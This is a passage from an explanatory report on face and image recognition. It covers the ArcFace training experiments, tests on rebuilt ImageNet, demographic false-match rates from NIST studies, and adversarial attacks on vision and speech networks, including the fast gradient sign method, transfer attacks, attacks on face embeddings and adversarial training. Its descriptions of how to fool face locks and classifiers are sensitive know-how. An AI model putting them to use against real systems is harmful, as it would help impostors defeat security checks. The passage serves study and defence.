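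To isolate the effect of the loss, the researchers trained the same 50-layer network with different losses on the same 500,000 photographs of 10,000 people. The table gives the accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild and on two harder tests, one comparing frontal with profile views and the other comparing photographs taken many years apart.

| Training loss | Labeled Faces in the Wild | Frontal and profile | Age gaps |
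|---|---|---|---|
| Angles only, no margin | 98.56% | 89.79% | 88.72% |
| Ordinary naming loss | 99.08% | 94.39% | 92.33% |
| Three photographs at a time | 98.98% | 91.90% | 89.98% |
| CosFace, a similar margin loss | 99.51% | 95.44% | 94.56% |
| ArcFace | 99.53% | 95.56% | 95.15% |

How much ArcFace improved accuracy depends on what it is compared with. On pairs of photos with an age gap, it made 57% fewer errors than the version without a margin and 37% fewer than the ordinary loss. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, it beat CosFace by about one pair in 6,000, which is too small a difference to matter.

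On people who were not in the training data, ArcFace, a margin loss, mostly pulled photographs of the same person together. The average angle between a photograph and its person's centre fell from 34° to 28°, while the angle between neighbouring people rose only from 65.6° to 66.6°.

Deng and colleagues then kept the loss and a 100-layer network fixed and varied the training data. Their test searched a gallery of 1.58 million photographs at a strict threshold. Trained on the 500,000 photographs, the network identified 26.6% of people correctly. Trained on 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people, it identified 81.0%. It did slightly worse, at 80.3%, when trained on a third set with about twice as many people, so accuracy depends on more than the number of people in the training data.

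*WebFace260M* (2022) compared training sets in the same way and also found that both quantity and quality matter. Training on a new collection of 42 million photographs instead of the 5.8 million cut the share of same-person pairs rejected from 3.97% to 2.30%, at a false match rate of one in 10,000. But training on a random tenth of the new collection, about 4 million photographs, also gave better results than training on the older and larger public sets.

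These figures don't show that data matters more than the loss, because the researchers compared losses on fairly easy tests and training sets on very hard ones, where there was more room to improve. Separating the two effects would require training with every combination of loss and data and scoring all the resulting models on the same test. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026) varies both in this way, still using the ArcFace and CosFace losses, but it studies whether embeddings reveal who was in the training data.

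### What lower average error does for security

Better training makes it harder for an impostor to pass by simply presenting his own face. In Deng and colleagues' strictest test, which allowed one false match in a billion comparisons, the larger training set raised the share of same-person pairs accepted from 21% to 79%. An operator can therefore set a much stricter threshold without rejecting most legitimate users.

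The researchers chose all the changes in these experiments to lower the average error on inputs like the training data, not to resist someone who designs an input to cause an error. The training objectives of AlexNet and ArcFace are both averages over the training images. If one image in a million has a loss of 10, it adds only 0.00001 to the average, so training has almost no effect on that image's loss.

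More data would help very little against Goodfellow's attacker, who finds one mistake and resends it. His example requires an error rate of about one in 10,000. At an exponent of −0.3, reaching that rate from 2% would take about 47 million times as much training data, even if the power law held that far.

Of the methods in these experiments, altering the training images comes closest to preparing a network for manipulated ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues shifted, mirrored and recoloured their images at random, but random changes are very unlikely to match those an attacker would find using the gradient. Training a network to resist an attacker's changes is a separate method, which none of these experiments used.

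ArcFace's margin separates the embeddings of unaltered training photographs, but it doesn't limit how far a small change to a photograph can move its embedding.

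## Repeat tests on new, unmanipulated inputs

By the end of 2015, networks had matched or beaten a practised person on ImageNet, but every comparison used the same collection of photographs, which researchers had used for years to choose between network designs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the networks' scores would hold on new photographs chosen in the same way. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, although nobody had altered the photographs or chosen them to fool the networks.

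### ImageNet rebuilt

The makers of ImageNet had searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each category and asked Mechanical Turk workers which results showed it. Recht and colleagues repeated both steps. They collected photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals, showed them to workers in the same format with similar instructions, and removed by hand those that didn't match their category. Their main test set has 10,000 photographs, ten for each category.

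On the new images, top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best network, from 78.3% to 67.0% for a 152-layer residual network, and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet. The top-5 accuracy of the best network of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%, close to the 89% that the 2013 competition winner had scored on the old images.

Chance can't explain a drop this large, because with 10,000 photographs it would shift a score by only about one point either way. A more plausible suspicion was overuse of the old test. Researchers had tried so many designs on the same pictures that they might have kept the ones that happened to suit those pictures. In that case the newest networks, which had benefited most from this selection, should have gained little on new photographs. Recht and colleagues found the opposite:

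new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

For each point the networks gained on the old test, they gained 1.11 points on the new one, and their ranking hardly changed. The progress since 2012 was therefore real. The experiment can't rule out that overuse of the old test had inflated every network's score by the same amount.

That leaves some difference between the old and new pictures. The researchers tested how much the choice of pictures matters by making two more test sets from the same Flickr results, selecting pictures by the share of workers who had agreed that each one showed its category.

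| How the researchers chose the pictures | Average share of workers who agreed | Change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the agreement on the original pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random, if at least 70% of workers agreed | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the most agreement in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet the average score varies by 14 points between them. This weakens any claim of human-level accuracy based on a lead of one or two points. But agreement among workers doesn't fully explain the drop. Agreement was 71% for the original pictures and slightly higher for the matched set, so the matched set should have been slightly easier by this measure.

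### Trained people on the same photographs

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to accepting only one label for pictures that show several ImageNet categories, such as a desk with a laptop and a mouse. These pictures are more common in the new set. The old labels had other faults too. When raters reassessed them for *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), 3,163 of the 50,000 pictures were left with no label.

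Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) corrected for ambiguous labels in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Three of them judged every label that any of 72 networks had proposed for 40,683 old and new photographs. When any correct label counted, the networks were still about 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. Ambiguous labels therefore probably account for around half of the original drop in accuracy.

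The researchers then measured human accuracy. Five members of the team studied the 1,000 categories, wrote a guide to the confusing ones and consulted a dog-show judge about the breeds. Each then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new photographs, shuffled together, at a median of 26 seconds per picture. The table shows the share of pictures that they and the networks labelled correctly. The last two columns leave out animals and other organisms.

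| Who or what labelled | Old | New | Old, objects only | New, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-layer residual network | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A (lowest score) | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

Each person's overall score changed by less than a point between the old photographs and the new ones. The best network's score fell by 5.9 points, even though it had learned from a billion Instagram photographs. It trailed person E by 18 photographs in 1,000 on the old set, a gap barely larger than chance would produce, and by 69 in 1,000 on the new set.

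These results also cast doubt on the claim that networks passed human accuracy in object recognition in early 2015. All five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the networks of that time. They had learned the categories thoroughly, unlike the annotator who set the earlier human baseline. Three of them scored slightly higher than even the best network of 2020.

The participants were unusually motivated, and three of them had seen the test pictures and their labels at least six months earlier. Memory can't explain the main result, because the two who had never seen the pictures scored 94.8% and 96.5% on the new set. The team also decided which of its own answers were acceptable, though it mixed in networks' answers to reduce bias. It is uncertain whether people with less training would maintain their accuracy on new pictures as well. But in a smaller check on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues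 found that the new pictures that were hardest for networks were not significantly harder for people.

People and networks also made mistakes on different photographs. All five people mislabelled the same ten, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks mislabelled the same 27, including one of a cup and one of a nail.

### Why old and new scores rise together

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why networks of very different quality lose accuracy in such a regular way. Suppose each picture has a difficulty τ, each network has a skill s, and the network labels the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the difficulties in a test also follow a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

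accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If a new test is harder on average but its difficulty has the same spread, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every network. The published scores fit this well. The number falls by 0.36 for the best network (from 0.95 to 0.59), by 0.34 for the 152-layer network, and by 0.31 for AlexNet, which is far less accurate. The researchers don't claim that this explanation is true. If it is roughly right, the added difficulty must affect networks much more than people.

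In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models. After converting accuracies to this bell-curve scale, they fitted straight lines and measured the fit by R², which is 1 if every model lies exactly on the line. R² was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on the old and rebuilt tests, and 0.984 for satellite photographs taken in later years. On CIFAR-10, a larger network, longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line. This suggests that much of what raised benchmark scores also raises accuracy on new inputs, but that networks still lose accuracy in the same pattern when the inputs change.

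The pattern has exceptions, and some matter to anyone who buys a system based on its benchmark score. In one task, models looked for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital whose slides were not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. The hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and accuracy at the familiar hospitals did not predict which models would do well at the new one. The pattern also failed to hold on CIFAR-10 images with random pixel noise.

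More accurate models can even do worse on new inputs. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that this can happen when training labels contain errors and the inputs have many features irrelevant to the task. A model can use these features to memorise the wrong labels, which may barely reduce its accuracy on familiar inputs but reduce it greatly when the features change. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) also finds that more accurate models can do worse on new inputs, using datasets that weren't designed to show this.

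### Unusual poses and distorted pictures

The rebuilt ImageNet was made to resemble the original as closely as possible, but Barbu, Mayo and colleagues designed *ObjectNet* to be different. They photographed objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints, so that networks could not rely on typical settings to identify them. Performance dropped by 40 to 45% compared with other benchmarks. This is much better evidence than Goodfellow's single apple in a mesh bag that networks, at least those of 2019, do poorly in unfamiliar settings. The evidence about people is weaker, because TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) reports that they generally have no problem identifying the objects but gives no score.

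In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 networks on the same pictures. They changed the pictures in 17 ways, for example by adding noise, lowering the contrast, rotating them or reducing them to silhouettes. The human participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, making 85,120 judgements in total.

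The best networks were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Training on more photographs improved accuracy more than any new design did. A network trained on 300 million photographs outperformed people by a wide margin on average.

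The two experiments tested people under very different conditions, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Shankar and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for a fifth of a second, long enough for only one glance, to make the comparison fair to networks that process each picture in a single pass. They expect people would do better with more time. In Shankar and colleagues' experiment, trained people with 26 seconds and good reference material beat the best network on new photographs. The same program's accuracy would therefore compare differently with that of a guard who glances at a screen and that of an examiner who studies a picture.

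Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether people and networks fail on the same pictures. Two judges who are each right 95% of the time will agree on most pictures even if their mistakes are unrelated: both are right on 0.95² of the pictures and both wrong on 0.05², or 90.5% in total. The researchers therefore measured agreement beyond chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

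If the two judges agree on 92% of pictures, their consistency is 0.015/0.095, or about 0.16. On the 12 sets where networks did better than people, their consistency with people was low, and no higher for more accurate networks. On the other five sets, consistency rose with accuracy. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures with their captions, came closest to making the same mistakes as people. So a network that matches human accuracy on distorted pictures may still get wrong the pictures that people find easy.

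### Speech from many sources

IBM's 2017 recogniser did worse on other telephone calls, and Deep Speech 2 did worse in noise. OpenAI tried to make recognition less dependent on the source of the recording by training on far more varied speech. Its Whisper model, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), learned from 680,000 hours of recordings, over 50 times as much as Deep Speech 2's largest training set. The recordings and their transcripts came from the internet, and some transcripts were wrong. According to the survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), the variety made Whisper more robust to noise, accents and different speaking styles. Whisper is often competitive with systems tuned for a particular benchmark, even without training on that benchmark.

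A score obtained this way is better evidence of how a recogniser will perform on unfamiliar recordings, because the system has not adapted to the source of the test. It is still hard to tell how unfamiliar the recordings are. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the boundary between familiar and new inputs is blurred for networks trained on huge private collections. Being competitive with other programs also doesn't show that a system matches people.

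### False matches between groups of people

A face recognition system's error rates can change with who uses it, even if the photographs are excellent. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million US government photographs of 8.49 million people and compared errors by sex, age, and race or country of birth.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. With good photographs from immigration applications, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. However, several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces. False match rates were also higher for women than for men, and for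 children and old people than for the middle-aged.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false non-matches and false matches have different causes. False non-matches depend strongly on the photograph, and can result from too little light on dark skin, too much on fair skin, or a camera set at the wrong height for a very tall person. On poor border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had more false non-matches, while on standardised mugshots African American and white people had the fewest. False matches occur mainly because two faces look alike, and they occur even with flawless photographs. A group's false match rate can be high because the training data contained too few of its members for the network to learn to tell them apart.

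The different rates matter because a system normally applies one threshold to everyone. Suppose it falsely matches one pair in 100,000 in one group and one in 1,000 in another. A thief, using no mask or altered image, tries his own face on 200 locks that belong to people of his own sex, age and origin. He has a 0.2% chance of opening at least one if he is in the first group and an 18% chance if he is in the second. A single false match rate for the whole population would hide this difference.

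Later tests show that large differences are avoidable but still occur. NIST's 2022 follow-up found less bias than before, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, though it was hard to say by how much. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers searches of a gallery of about 350,000 people. Its examples include false alarm rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for East European women. For another algorithm in the examples, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

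NIST warns that these ratios depend on who is in the gallery, since a larger group offers more chances of a false match. The gallery contains about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 East European women and 11,000 West African women. If women match falsely only with others from their own region, the ratio per comparison is about 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women, which are much closer than the headline ratios of 200 and 19.

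Grother and colleagues caution against the common mistake of confusing face recognition with guessing a person's sex from a photograph. Two widely cited studies that found poor accuracy on Black women tested programs that do the latter. Because algorithms differ so much, Grother and colleagues also advise operators to measure their own algorithm on their own images.

### Ordinary variation and deliberate attack

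A secure system must stay accurate on ordinary new inputs, because a system that fails on them is easy to attack. The best network in Shankar and colleagues' experiment mislabelled 4.5% of the old photographs and 10.4% of the new ones. Goodfellow's attacker, who needs only one mistake, would take about 22 tries on average to find it with photographs like the old ones and about 10 with photographs like the new ones.

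Good performance on these tests is not sufficient for security, because none of them searched for the inputs that a particular model gets wrong. The testers chose new pictures by a fixed procedure or distorted pictures without targeting the model's weaknesses, and Geirhos and colleagues limit their conclusions to non-adversarial inputs. Recht and colleagues note that networks withstand random changes to an image much better than changes tuned to fool them. A network could easily do well on images with added noise and still fail completely under attack.

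Conversely, training a network to resist small adversarial changes does not guarantee that it will handle new or randomly distorted pictures better. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained this way. Its accuracy on the new pictures fell almost exactly as much as the general trend predicted, so the training had brought no benefit there. Geirhos and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks with the same kind of training and found that the stronger the training, the worse they coped with random distortions. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop in accuracy.

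*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Models that were more robust to artificial changes, including noise, simulated weather and adversarial examples, were often little or no more robust to natural differences between sets of photographs. An operator who expects both unfamiliar users and attackers therefore has to test for each separately.

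On ordinary tests, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks of very different designs tend to make mistakes on the same pictures, which directly helps an attacker. They suspect that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts, which would also help explain why an image designed to fool one network often fools another.

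## Attack experiments on digital images and recordings

In 2013 researchers reported that they could make a network mislabel every photograph they tried by changing the pixels so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. In most such experiments, researchers alter the digital file directly and know the network's weights, which is more access than many real attackers have. The results show how badly a network can perform when someone searches for its mistakes.

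### From spam filters to photographs

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the research to 2004, when spam was the main concern. Spam filters had worked well until spammers learned to insert harmless words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this as a game between a filter and a spammer.

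The spam filter gives each word a score, which is the logarithm of how many times more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate email. It adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer who knows the scores looks for the easiest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. Suppose a message is 3 points over. If misspelling one word removes 2 points and adding the word "meeting" removes another 1.2, those two changes get the message through.

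Dalvi and colleagues built a filter designed to account for these changes, and it did much better against them than an ordinary filter. But they assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer doesn't expect the filter to adapt. Real spammers kept changing their methods. In 2005 they began putting text into images, and when filters were developed that could extract it, they covered the text with CAPTCHA-like noise.

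By 2013 some researchers thought that more complex classifiers might be safe from attack. One team had attacked its own detector of malicious PDF files, and only 0.025% of the files got through. Biggio and Roli explain that this attack was designed for simpler classifiers that only add up weighted scores. They and their colleagues decided to use the classifier's gradient, because it shows which changes to the input would have the most effect.

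*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) described an attack that gets malicious PDF files past detectors. The detectors counted about 100 keywords in each file and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might corrupt the file. Adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past a detector that used a weighted sum of the counts.

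Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool because their gradient was almost zero for many files, which gave the attack no direction to follow. The researchers then added a term that moved each file towards known harmless ones, and the attack succeeded far more often. The networks had seemed secure only because the first attack was too weak. Researchers would repeat the mistake of judging a defence by a weak attack many times.

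Later in 2013, a different group found the same weakness while trying to understand what networks learn. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change r that would make a network f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise the size of r, subject to f(x + r) = l

According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers expected to see changes to the background or to the object's shape, but the altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. The method worked on every image and network they tried, including AlexNet, which labeled a variety of altered photographs as an ostrich. Across 64 examples, the average change was about 0.65% of the brightness range, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

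Random changes of this size would have had almost no effect. On handwritten digits, changes designed to cause errors reduced accuracy to zero with a strength of about 6% of the brightness range. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the system still identified 51% of them correctly.

Goodfellow says most researchers had no interest in adversarial examples until recognition began to work. Before then, nearly any input could fool an object recogniser, and researchers were more surprised when it succeeded than when it failed. This explanation fits the timing, since AlexNet had won the ImageNet competition only a year earlier. It doesn't apply to spam and malware researchers, who faced opponents long before their classifiers were accurate. By late 2017, Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on the subject in two years.

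### The fast gradient sign method

The search for the smallest change was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J)

Here ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the same amount ε. Suppose three pixels have values of 0.500, 0.200 and 0.900, their gradients are 3, −0.01 and 0.4, and ε is 0.004. The new values are 0.504, 0.196 and 0.904. The second pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is 300 times smaller in magnitude, because ε limits the change to each pixel separately.

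This version pushes the network towards any wrong answer. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker calculates the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes. An impostor trying to open a face lock needs this targeted version.

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet was 60% confident that a photograph showed a panda. After a one-step change to the pixels, it was 99% confident that the photograph showed a gibbon. Goodfellow notes that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit image printed in the paper. Saving the picture in an ordinary format would therefore have removed the change, so an attacker would have had to feed the more precise numbers straight into the network.

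Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, on handwritten digits. People can still read the altered digits easily because the originals are almost purely black and white. A network that had misclassified fewer than 1% of ordinary digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. With an ε of 0.1, another network misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images, with an average confidence of 96.6%. An operator therefore can't stop these attacks by rejecting low-confidence answers.

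The method was less effective on ImageNet. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites a top-1 error of 63% to 69% for values of ε from 2 to 32. Making ε 16 times as large made little difference, probably because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide far from that image.

The third of the pictures that withstood the one-step attack may still be vulnerable to a stronger one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the one-step method was designed for speed, not to find the smallest change. An attack works better if it takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping the total change within ε. A network's accuracy under the one-step attack is therefore only an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

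### How tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in pockets that are rare but scattered so densely that almost every image is near one. Many researchers blamed the vulnerability on the complexity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that even the simplest classifier is vulnerable if its input contains enough numbers.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights and η the list of changes to the pixels, then

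new score = w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then pushes the score the same way. With n pixel values and an average weight of size m, the score rises by

ε × m × n

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose the weights in a linear classifier's "gibbon" score average 0.01 in size. Changing every value by one brightness step, 1/255, in the direction that raises the score then adds 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, a picture that scored −3 goes from a 5% probability of showing a gibbon to 95%.

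Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so visible noise may do less harm than an invisible designed change. If all the weights have size 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down at random, the score typically shifts by only about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than with the designed change. Attacks on small pictures need a larger ε because there are fewer pixels to change. With the same weights, moving each of a digit's 784 pixels by 1/255 would shift the score by only 0.03.

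Parts of a deep network are nearly linear, though the whole is not. AlexNet's rule of replacing negative results with zero leaves positive results unchanged, and the large gradient that made training faster also helps an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that models that are easy to train are also easy to fool. At least one of the changes that raised accuracy therefore did not make a network's mistakes harder for an attacker to find. Older designs were also vulnerable, since the digit networks that Szegedy and colleagues fooled used the curve that AlexNet had abandoned.

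There is good evidence for the linear explanation. Simple linear classifiers fail in the same way, and one that distinguished 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate under attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues steadily moved a picture in the direction of the attack, the network's scores changed almost linearly, and its answers were wrong over a wide range rather than in a small pocket.

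However, Goodfellow and colleagues accept that this explanation doesn't account for every mistake. The ImageNet results also suggest that large networks are far from linear over longer distances. If they were linear, a much larger step would have caused many more errors.

By the same reasoning, networks should give confident answers to meaningless inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit-recognition network 10,000 images of random noise, it assigned a probability above one half to some digit for 98.35% of them. They then took noise images the size of CIFAR-10 pictures and used one gradient step to push each towards a chosen category. This worked 75.3% of the time on average, but only 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes, the hardest category, so an attacker would need about four tries to get noise classified as an aeroplane. A gallery with thousands of faces would probably be harder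 to attack this way than a network with ten categories, because a step towards one person may also raise another person's score.

### Fooling a model the attacker can't inspect

Szegedy and colleagues used three digit-recognition networks to measure transfer, which is how often images altered to fool one network also fool another. Networks A and B had different numbers of units but learned from the same 30,000 images. Network C had the same design as A but learned from 30,000 other images. The table shows the errors each network made on test images altered to fool A.

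| Change to the images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A, about 6% of the brightness range | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change enlarged to 10% | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 10% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Images changed just enough to fool one network rarely fooled a second network trained on different data. Making the changes about two-thirds larger raised the second network's errors sevenfold. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should involve the smallest possible change. An attacker wants the classifier to be confidently wrong, and will use as large a change as the situation allows.

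Transfer probably occurs because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so changing an image in the same direction misleads all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by showing images designed to fool a deep network to a simple linear model. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A third type of model, which responds only to inputs close to stored examples, gave the same wrong digit as the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. These results support the idea of a shared linear component but leave much of the agreement unexplained.

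An attacker without full knowledge of a system can improve the chance of success by training a substitute that imitates it. Biggio and colleagues sent 100 PDF files to their detector, recorded how it classified them and trained a substitute on the results. Attacks designed for the substitute were only slightly less successful against the detector than attacks based on full knowledge of it.

An attacker who can't send trial inputs to the target can improve the chance of success by designing the attack against several other models at once. Goodfellow reproduces an experiment in which Liu and colleagues (2016) designed images to fool four ImageNet networks and then tested them on a fifth. The fifth network classified between 0% and 6% of the images correctly, depending on which network had been left out. The typical change to an image was about 17 brightness steps out of 255, roughly ten times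 as large as the changes that fooled AlexNet in 2013. Any wrong answer counted as a success, so the experiment is strong evidence that attackers can make an unfamiliar network fail, but much weaker evidence that they can make it identify the attacker as a particular person.

### Face embeddings and transcripts

A face verification system compares embeddings instead of choosing a label, so the attacker replaces the loss with a distance. Let f(x) be the embedding of the attacker's photograph and f(t) that of an authorised user's. The attacker looks for a change η that solves

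minimise d(f(x + η), f(t)), with no pixel changed by more than ε

and stops once the distance falls below the system's threshold. Someone who wants to avoid identification does the opposite and increases the distance from earlier photographs of themselves. Both use the gradient with respect to the pixels, as before.

A false match rate of one in a million describes only unaltered faces, so it doesn't show how hard it is to alter a photograph to match another person. A stricter threshold makes the attacker move the embedding further, but the rate doesn't show how much the photograph would have to change.

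Biggio and Roli describe an experiment with iCub, a humanoid robot that recognises 28 household objects. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a separate classifier uses it to name the object. The researchers altered a picture of laundry detergent until the system classified it as a cup. With larger changes, the picture's embedding became indistinguishable from those of real cups, although the picture still looked nothing like one. A defence that rejected pictures with embeddings unlike any in the training data stopped only the smaller changes. Face recognition systems also rely on similar embeddings meaning similar things, but an experiment with household objects can't show how often an attack on faces would succeed.

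Szegedy and colleagues calculated a limit on how much a small change to the input can alter a network's output. Each layer can enlarge a change by at most a certain factor, and multiplying these factors gives a limit for the whole network. For AlexNet's eight layers, the factors range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A small product would have guaranteed that tiny changes are harmless, but one this large leaves open whether they are.

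Speech recognition is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The attacker calculates the loss for a false transcript and adjusts the recording to lower that loss. A five-second clip with 16,000 measurements per second contains 80,000 numbers, and tiny changes to many of them can add up, as they do in a picture.

Carlini and Wagner developed an attack of this kind in 2018. In a talk that October, *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning*, Carlini (2018) presented two clips that DeepSpeech, Mozilla's recogniser, had transcribed, one as "most of them were staring quietly at the big table" and the other as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. The example shows how much control an attacker can have over a transcript, but not how often the attack works. The attack is also harder when the recording is played aloud than when it is submitted as a file, because the room and the microphone alter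 the sound.

These experiments, done between 2013 and 2018, used networks built for a single task. The general-purpose image and speech models of 2025 and 2026 also have gradients, so anyone with the weights can try the same attack calculation on them. The older networks' error rates can't be used to estimate how often it would succeed.

### Training on attacked images

The most direct defence is to attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. This is adversarial training. Where ordinary training looks for the weights w with the lowest average loss, adversarial training looks for

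min over w of the average of [ max over η of J(x + η, y) ], with no pixel changed by more than ε

Adversarial training finds the worst allowed change to each training image and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. Finding the true worst change is too slow, so the training program approximates it with an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, gave equal weight to the ordinary and attacked versions of each digit, and compared the result with other possible defences.

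| Defence | Errors under the one-step attack |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| Training with every pixel randomly moved up or down by ε | 86.2% |
| Training with random noise of up to ε | 90.4% |
| Combining twelve networks | 91.1% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% |

Random noise fails as a defence because its effects mostly cancel out. An attacker can design one change that fools a whole ensemble of networks. This matters because DeepFace and Microsoft's speech system both reached their best scores with ensembles.

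Adversarial training also improved accuracy on unaltered digits. A large network's error rate fell from 1.14% to 0.78%. For a while, it seemed that accuracy and security might improve together.

Goodfellow reports that the defended network resisted the attack used in its training but not attacks that used more computation. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that networks trained this way were fooled less often by attackers who knew their weights than by attackers who didn't. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so the attacks that used the weights must have missed some of the networks' mistakes. The same pattern had already appeared in the 2014 results, where images designed for the undefended network caused a 19.6% error rate in the defended one, slightly more than images designed for the defended network itself.

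Madry and colleagues (2018) trained networks on images altered by a stronger attack, which changes an image in many small steps. Goodfellow writes that their digit-recognition network withstood months of public attempts to break it, but this held only while attackers obeyed a limit on the change to each pixel. Others could break it when they limited the sum of the changes over all pixels instead, and a real attacker doesn't have to obey either limit. Goodfellow had hoped that a simple method would make networks robust in general, and calls the outcome disappointing.

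The stronger training also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. If a share a of the inputs comes from attackers, a model's overall accuracy is

(1 − a) × ordinary accuracy + a × robust accuracy

Goodfellow compared an undefended ImageNet network with one protected by adversarial logit pairing, an extension of adversarial training that was then the leading defence. The defended network was more accurate overall only if attackers supplied more than about 7.1% of the pictures. This implies that it gained about 13 points of accuracy on attackers' pictures for each point it lost on ordinary ones.

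Goodfellow's calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but the break-even point depends on how much harm each kind does. If an error caused by an attacker does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the defence is worth using once attacks exceed about 0.4% of inputs. He warns that the comparison may overstate the benefit, since a better attack could lower the defence's accuracy. Later in 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye defeated the defence with a stronger attack.

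### Defences that hid the gradient

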